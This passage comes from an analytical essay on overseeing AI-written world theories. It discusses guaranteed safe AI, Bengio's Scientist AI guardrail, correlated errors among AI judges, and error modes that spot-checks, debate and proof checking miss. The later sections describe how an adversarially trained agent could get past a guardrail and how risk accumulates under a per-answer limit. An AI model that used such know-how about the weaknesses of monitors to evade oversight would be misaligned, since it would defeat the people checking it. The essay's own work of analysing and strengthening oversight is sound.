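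Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, helped. Two versions of this method flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, so they still missed most of them. They wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the correct notes.

A theory of the world has no transcript from which overseers can list facts. The best substitute is a second, independently built theory, whose mechanisms overseers can list and look for in the first. This is becoming more practical. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program and has revived interest in the idea.

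Independent authors can leave out the same thing, though. Knight and Leveson's students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Similarly, every theory built from the medical records of 1988 might have omitted grapefruit juice.

Comparisons would also produce many false alarms. When Djaffal and colleagues had language models describe the same simple game three times, all three versions were equivalent in only 15 of 45 cases. Someone would have to separate important gaps from harmless differences in how two theories divide up the world.

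Another approach is to make gaps visible. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models notice deleted text, and found that they did much better when a placeholder marked each deletion. Overseers could require a theory to have an entry for every pair of drug and enzyme, even if most entries are "no effect". A missing mechanism would then become a false entry, which a reviewer could sample in a spot-check or a debater could attack. But the grid would cover only what somebody had thought to include, and in 1988 nobody would have included grapefruit juice.

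### Mechanisms that are right alone but wrong together

Ibuprofen can narrow the vessels that carry blood into the kidney's filters. The kidney normally compensates by narrowing the vessels that carry blood out, which keeps the pressure up. Ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, interferes with this response. Most people can take either drug safely, but the combination can cause kidney failure, especially in someone who is dehydrated.

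Suppose a theory correctly assigns each of two drugs an extra 0.1% yearly risk of kidney failure (the numbers here are invented). It adds the risks of different drugs together, which is about right for most combinations, so it predicts an extra 0.2% for a patient who takes both. The true figure is 2%. The theory may even describe the kidney's blood vessels correctly elsewhere but not use that description to calculate the risk.

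A doctor who reviewed either drug's mechanism on its own would approve it. A random sample of 3,000 mechanisms out of a million has about a nine-in-a-million chance of including both. For a 50% chance, reviewers would have to sample about 707,000. Even if a sample of 3,000 did include both, a reviewer might not connect them, because the sample would contain about 4.5 million pairs.

The other methods are little better at catching this error. The two drugs may belong to different branches of a summary tree. A debate that narrows a million mechanisms down to one would end at a true mechanism. An explanation for a patient who takes both drugs would give a doctor the best chance of noticing the error, because it would show the two risks side by side.

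Knight and Leveson found a real error of this kind. Four of the 27 students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic. The researchers had told everyone to compare numbers with a function of limited precision, which was reasonable on its own. But the cosine of 0° is 1 and the cosine of 1° is about 0.9998, so such a function can treat two different angles as equal, and the combination produced wrong answers.

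The best remedy is to test whole subsystems. Overseers could use everything the theory contains about kidneys to predict outcomes for patients whose outcomes they already know, making sure to include patients who took unusual combinations of drugs. This tests how mechanisms work together without anyone having to guess which pair is at fault.

If overseers divide a million mechanisms into 1,000 subsystems of 1,000 each, only 0.1% of the 500 billion pairs of mechanisms fall within a single subsystem. Sensible grouping will put many of the important pairs together, but it might separate drugs that interact, such as ibuprofen, filed under pain, and ramipril, filed under the heart. Testing every pair of subsystems would cover all the pairs of mechanisms, but it would take about 500,000 tests, or 50 reviewer-years at ten minutes each. Each test could also try only a few of the situations in which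 the two subsystems might interact.

### Familiar words with shifted meanings

Suppose a theory uses the term "serious muscle damage" in its mechanisms for simvastatin. Nearly all the data on muscle damage come from hospital records, so the term gradually comes to mean damage that a doctor recorded. The two meanings agree for patients who see a doctor. But if a hospital proposed cancelling follow-up appointments, the theory would predict less "muscle damage" because doctors would record less of it, and a guardrail that relied on this prediction would approve the plan.

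If the theory gave a term a new meaning, every mechanism that uses the term would still read naturally. Queries about past patients would get the right answers, since the outcomes come from the same records. Explanations and summaries would repeat the term, and a proof checker applies the rules of logic to a symbol regardless of what it stands for. A debater might notice if two mechanisms used the term differently, but not if the whole theory used the new meaning consistently.

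Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in AI-written theories. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In that study, language models wrote tests to decide whether a program is correct. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the programs that a thorough reference test accepted, because the models had added requirements that were not in the instructions. "Correct" therefore meant something much narrower in the tests than in the instructions. Yet the same models were fairly good at judging single programs, so a few questions about examples might not have revealed the difference. The models wrote their tests without reasoning first. Reasoning first helped one newer model but not another.

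Overseers can guard against shifts in a term's meaning by defining the term with a measurement. For example, they could define serious muscle damage by the blood level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases. They could then measure that level in randomly chosen patients, including some who never see a doctor, and compare the results with the theory's predictions.

Chen and colleagues similarly discarded any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. The remaining sets wrongly rejected at most 5% of correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% before filtering, but only 5% to 39% of the sets were kept.

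The harder problem is that many of the terms a guardrail needs, such as "harm", have no such measurement. Overseers could replace "harm" with a long list of measurable harms, but the list would leave out any that nobody had thought of, which is the problem of missing mechanisms again.

### False beliefs that everyone shares

In the 1980s many doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives. In a trial reported in 1989, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

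An AI system trained on the medical writing of 1988 would probably have put this belief in its theory. A human reviewer would have learned it at medical school, and the AI summarizer and debaters would have learned it from the same journals. They would all have approved the mechanism and every step of an explanation based on it.

AI models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

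*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement: models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting gave no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

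A standard formula converts correlation into the number of independent reviewers that a panel is worth:

effective reviewers = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 in the panel of nine AI judges, which makes the panel equivalent to only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of people were about twice as independent. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of 0.9, twelve reviewers are equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones.

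The share of questions that every model gets wrong depends on the task. Chen found that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Every question in a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, there were 10 that no model got right. Writing a theory is more like answering without options, so shared failures may be common there too. Newer models will solve some of these problems, but the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that the errors these models still make may overlap even more.

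Choosing checkers from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read from the internal activations of 15 models whether each model accepted a claim. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of classifier, using different families showed no benefit.

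The arithmetic explains why. If two checks each miss a share p of errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For p = 10%, this is 1% if the checks are independent, 3.3% if their correlation is 0.26, and 4.2% if it is 0.36. More accurate checks would reduce both terms.

Two models that share a false belief can also pass a consistency check, as Gorbett and colleagues point out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Finding such an error requires outside information.

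New experiments are the best such source, because their results don't depend on what anybody believes. Overseers should get the theory's prediction before each experiment. If they picked 300 mechanisms at random, tested each with a decisive experiment and found no failures, they could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the theory's mechanisms are false. That 1% would include any false mechanisms that every reviewer believed.

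But 300 trials like the one in 1989 would take years and a lot of money, and some experiments would be too dangerous to run. An experiment also tests only what its designers vary. Researchers discovered the effect of grapefruit juice by accident, while studying alcohol.

### Which methods can catch which errors

| Method | Missing mechanism | Right alone, wrong together | Shifted meaning | Shared false belief |
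|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-checks | No, there is nothing to draw | Hardly ever, as a sample rarely contains both parts | Rarely, as each fragment reads naturally | No, the reviewer agrees with it |
| Queries | If known outcomes depend on the mechanism | If the questions include the combination | If outcomes come from a separate measurement | If known outcomes contradict the belief |
| Local explanations | Only if the reader knows what should be there | Sometimes, in cases that involve both parts | Rarely, as they repeat the term | No, every step looks sound |
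| Summaries | Only if the reader knows what should be there | Rarely, as the parts may be in different branches | Rarely, as they repeat the term | No, they repeat the belief |
| Debate | If a debater suspects the gap | If a debater considers both parts together | If the theory uses the term inconsistently | No, if the debaters share the belief |
| Proof checking | No | Only if the parts formally contradict each other | No | No |
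| Best remedy | Comparison with independently built theories | Tests of whole subsystems | Definitions tied to measurements | Predictions of new experiments |
| Limit of the remedy | Authors may leave out the same thing | Too many combinations to test | Many important terms have no measurement | Slow, costly and sometimes dangerous |

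## Does the safety case survive if people can inspect only parts?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Undetected errors in a theory weaken a safety case only if the case relies on the theory being right. Two proposals for safe AI involve readable theories, and one relies on people reading them much more than the other does.

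### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI, a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

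Suppose an AI system recommends doses of simvastatin. The world model would describe how the dose and the patient's other medicines affect the drug's level in the blood. The specification might be that this level never exceeds five times the usual level, and the verifier would check every dose the system could recommend. The AI system could be an unreadable neural network, because the proof covers its recommendations, not its reasoning. But if the world model omits clarithromycin's effect on simvastatin levels, the verifier could produce a valid proof for a system whose doses cause severe muscle damage in patients taking both drugs.

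Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how doubts about the world model affect the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the evidence that ε is small, and experts can get that evidence most directly by reading the model.

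### Whether an unreadable theory can rank above Level 2

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to particular models from human science.
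- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the causal models, which a machine may have helped to write.
- Level 4: a computer has proved that the models are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model is needed, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect world models written by language models to reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4 on their scale, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. An unsurveyable theory can't reach Level 3, because nobody can fully audit it, even if every line is read by someone. The scale has no level for a theory that experts have audited only in part.

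Level 4 doesn't require human readers, so a huge theory could in principle skip Level 3. In practice this would work only for some subjects. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

They also allow parts of one system to have different levels. A hospital might have a Level 4 model of its infusion pumps, a Level 3 model of its 50 most common drugs and a Level 2 model of everything else. An answer about pumps and common drugs could then have a strong guarantee, as long as nothing in the Level 2 part can change that answer. This condition is hard to meet, as the clarithromycin example shows.

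By checking credence, the Level 2 test can protect people from the dangers that human science already recognizes, provided that the inference machine computes the weighted average over all theories well. If a theory has weight w and predicts harm with probability h, that average is at least w × h. Suppose pharmacologists have a model that puts the chance of harm from a drug combination at 60%, and tests show that the system gives this model a weight of 10%. The ideal estimate is then at least 6%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit blocks the combination whatever the unread theories predict.

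The test can't reveal a danger that no human model includes, and it can reward mistakes. In 1988, it would have favoured a system that was wrongly confident that encainide saves lives.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest favouring theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. A computer could run this check on every mechanism in a theory. Passing would be good evidence that the description matches the mechanism, though not that the mechanism is true.

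### The programme's turn to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the framework came out, funds research on these ideas. In its earlier plans, ARIA already assumed that people would need help with reading. It wanted AI assistants that would help people write and review world models and specifications, and sample possible courses of events for spot-checks.

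In May 2026 ARIA narrowed the programme to mathematical tools and cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* says the tools should let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified work at great speed and scale. Possible demonstrations include secure software, balancing an energy grid and designing clinical trials. ARIA hopes eventually to use AI safely in areas that now need a human in the loop.

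For software, leaving the checking to a computer is a sensible response to having too much to read, because people can often state exactly what the software must do. But this postpones the problem of theories about medicine or society.

### A limit on the chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The main safety argument for the Scientist AI, in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, is about how likely training is to produce a Predictor that would cause serious harm.

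Designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare two policies: using the Predictor behind its guardrail, and refusing to answer anything. A Predictor is dangerous if using it raises the odds of the harmful event by more than a factor that the designers have set. The theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

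Both terms depend on the training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. The ideal answers are the probabilities that follow exactly from the data and the prior weights. Bengio and colleagues divide all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
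- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

Suppose at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a billion. This holds at every step of training, because the same limit applies to every band that training might pass through. If the factor of 1,000, C_bad, were instead a trillion, the limit on this chance would be 1, and the theorem would rule out nothing.

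The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that C_bad exists. The hard part is to show that the product is small.

### Why the two terms might be small, and why they might not

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

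They give this figure only for illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on it. Suppose one Predictor in a million treats emotional dependence as a sign of recovery. That misunderstanding could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and R_shell would then be at least about one in a million. Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalizes such a misreading because it would clash with paraphrases and related statements. That should make it rarer, but nobody knows by how much.

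In an April 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the protection as covering anything that a randomly initialized network couldn't do unless someone was incredibly unlucky. The assumption is harder than this description suggests, because R_shell also covers low-loss bands, where a network with random weights happens to predict almost as well as a trained one. Such a network would be capable of much more than a typical random network.

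The case for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about, so nothing pushes training towards dangerous Predictors. These could still become more common by accident if they share a feature that training favours. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether measurements available during training, such as gradients, can predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they can, C_bad may be large.

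In practice, nobody can calculate either term directly. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band, and finding many would show that R_shell isn't small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is small. Even if researchers could recognize every dangerous Predictor, finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would only limit the dangerous share of that band to 0.1%, by the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would take a sample of three trillion.

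The paper gives a simpler argument for people who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal answers, so it becomes safe if a system that gives the ideal answers is safe. This argument doesn't need the assumption, but it doesn't show how much computing power is enough.

### What the theorem leaves out

No step of either argument requires anyone to read a theory. Causal models help define the ideal answers, but the Predictor could match those answers without writing out a model. The theorem would still hold if all its explanations were in a code nobody could read.

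Reading matters more for the dangers outside the theorem. The theorem measures harm by the ideal probabilities, not by what actually happens. Given the medical records of 1988, for example, the ideal answer might well have been that grapefruit juice is safe with felodipine. A Predictor trained on those records could have given this answer, harmed patients, and still counted as safe under the theorem.

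Bengio and colleagues say their safety case does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse and larger systems that act in the world.

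Overseers who could read the whole theory would look for false mechanisms, missing ones, bad combinations, shifted meanings and hidden agents. Only the search for hidden agents addresses the danger that the theorem covers, so the theorem can't make up for most of what overseers lose when they can't read everything.

### Which premises people can check

Overseers can read the training code in full to look for anything that rewards or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of its answers. They can also read the scaffolding, the ordinary software that sends questions to the Predictor and decides which answers to release. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited rules for every such decision.

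Reading the code may not show whether the stricter mathematical version of this premise holds. If a fair coin will decide some future event, that version requires training to treat a Predictor the same way as a mirror image of it with heads and tails swapped. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is difficult to test from behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the simpler rule about rewards is still unknown.

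The result depends not only on the code but also on which trained network people choose to keep. If they keep the one whose forecasts did best after release, they may reward a Predictor for making the world easier to predict. Overseers would therefore need records of these choices.

Developers could cause a milder version of this problem through their own inspections if they keep training new Predictors until one passes every check. The chance that the passing Predictor is dangerous is at most the chance for any newly trained Predictor, divided by the share that pass. Selecting this way can at most double the risk if half of them pass, but could multiply it by up to 1,000 if only one in 1,000 passes.

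The data are far too large to read, but sampling suits them well. Reviewers would check whether the labels correctly separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", which is usually easier than judging whether X is true. Even if reviewers would notice every error in a sample, finding none in 3,000 records could still leave a million wrong labels in a billion. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors wouldn't make much difference, which is plausible if the errors are scattered. A million errors that all present one company's claims about its drugs as measurements would be much worse. The safety argument assumes that nobody has arranged the errors like this.

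Overseers can also sample explanations to check whether the system explains people's statements by facts about the world. Bengio and colleagues propose testing the system with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said, and comparing paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements. Passing these tests would support the premise that the system's words mean what people think they mean, though a system whose meanings had shifted consistently could also pass.

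Harm estimates come from the neural network, so people can only query them. In the 2026 design, the guardrail checks how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with withholding it. If it allows the odds to double, a risk may rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, but also from 10% to 18%. Overseers can check many estimates of common harms against real outcomes, but testing can't show that the failure rate is low enough for the rare catastrophes that matter most.

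Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each released answer raises the odds of harm by 1% and the effects multiply, 1,000 answers raise the odds about 21,000-fold, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. After 2,000 answers, harm is almost certain. The paper therefore needs a further premise, that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole period of use if every estimate were ideal. The paper suggests giving the system a fixed risk budget to divide among its answers. People can read the code that enforces such a budget, but the network still estimates how much to deduct for each answer.

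No inspection of the theory can show that R_shell and C_bad are small, because both describe Predictors that training might have produced, and people have only the one it did produce. Inspecting the theory also can't show that the data contain every important hazard.

Partial inspection therefore affects the two proposals differently. At Level 3, guaranteed safe AI uses a full audit as its main evidence that the world model is right. If experts can read only parts, the proof remains valid, but the claim about the real world loses its support and the theory drops to Level 2. For the Scientist AI, inspection is secondary evidence against hidden goals. A suspicious explanation would be a good reason to stop using the system, while finding none adds a little confidence to an argument that rests on training. The case against hidden goals is about as strong with partial inspection as with a full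 reading, but it is still unproven. The case that the system's answers about harm are correct doesn't survive for open-ended use.

### Objections and Bengio's replies

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that answers from a system without goals could still be dangerous. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. Bengio would address such worries by having the guardrail check the plan before releasing it. Safety then depends on the harm estimate. If the theory underestimates the harm such an agent might do, the guardrail will release the plan, and reading a sample of the theory probably won't reveal the mistake.

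Bengio concedes that an agent trained to get past the guardrail would succeed, because no neural network is perfect. In the interview, he called the completely adversarial case "hopeless". His long-term solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network and keep the agent from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. But in the near term, LawZero wants to attach the guardrail to other companies' agents, which LawZero wouldn't control. Bengio expects this to reduce the risk and gain time, which is a much weaker claim than the theorem.

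The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a system that learns what "true" means from mathematics and science would also work for psychology or politics. Bengio replied that it would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, and that a guardrail could then refuse. This is a good answer for subjects with little evidence, but it works less well where the evidence is plentiful and misleading, as with encainide, because the system could be confidently wrong.

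Bengio objects that proofs of safety need a formula that returns 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, which he considers "essentially impossible" to write for matters that involve people and society. The Scientist AI would use ordinary language instead and treat ambiguity as uncertainty. If there is a 30% chance that "harm" is meant to include financial ruin, and a plan is certain to ruin someone financially, the estimated chance of harm is at least 30% and the guardrail blocks the plan. This helps only if the system recognizes that "harm" might include financial ruin. Dalrymple and colleagues place ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI system at only Level 2 on their scale for safety specifications, which runs from 0 to 7.

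A more practical objection is that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that critics fear this because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026, and Bengio estimates that a full-scale model would take billions. Fine-tuning an existing model would be cheaper, but the mathematical argument applies only to a Predictor trained from scratch. Bengio thinks a fine-tuned model would probably be fine anyway, but overseers would have only tests and inspections to rely on, so the gaps in partial inspection would matter much more.

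### Where limited use makes partial inspection enough

A narrow theory may be small enough to read. Three reviewers could each independently check all 5,000 mechanisms for an electricity grid in six months, which might justify Level 3. Comparing all 12.5 million pairs would still take 1,250 reviewer-years, so engineers would have to test how the mechanisms work together.

A grid provides many outcomes to test against. If the system makes a decision every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 a year. If the model's predictions contain no mistakes over 300,000 decisions, which takes just under three years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the error rate. At that rate, Dalrymple and colleagues' formula guarantees a 92% chance of a month without an error, but only a 35% chance of a year without one. This is acceptable if operators can correct an error before it causes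 a blackout, but not if a single error would be irreversible.

Abstention can guard against some hazards that nobody has found. A hospital might let the system approve only drug combinations that at least 3,000 patients in its records have taken without serious muscle damage. By the rule of three, the hospital could then be 95% confident that the risk is at most 0.1%, whether or not the theory is right, as long as future patients and their care resemble those in the records. But the system would have to refuse rare combinations, including some that patients need.

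Refusing to answer isn't always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis. For example, if a system refuses to recommend treatment for a stroke, the patient could die as a result.

Stricter limits on harm give more influence to theories that predict danger. If two theories fit the data equally well, and the shorter one predicts no harm while the longer one predicts that harm is certain, the longer one can block the action under a 5% limit if it is at most four bits longer. Under a 0.1% limit, it can be up to nine bits longer. A stricter limit would also make the guardrail block many more harmless actions, so Bengio thinks society should choose the limit.

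A stricter standard for the whole system also weakens the theorem. If designers tolerate less added risk, more Predictors count as dangerous and R_shell may rise. The Predictors that still count as safe would be safer, but the probability of getting one would be harder to guarantee. If no theory includes the hazard, as with grapefruit juice in 1988, even a very strict limit may not block the action.
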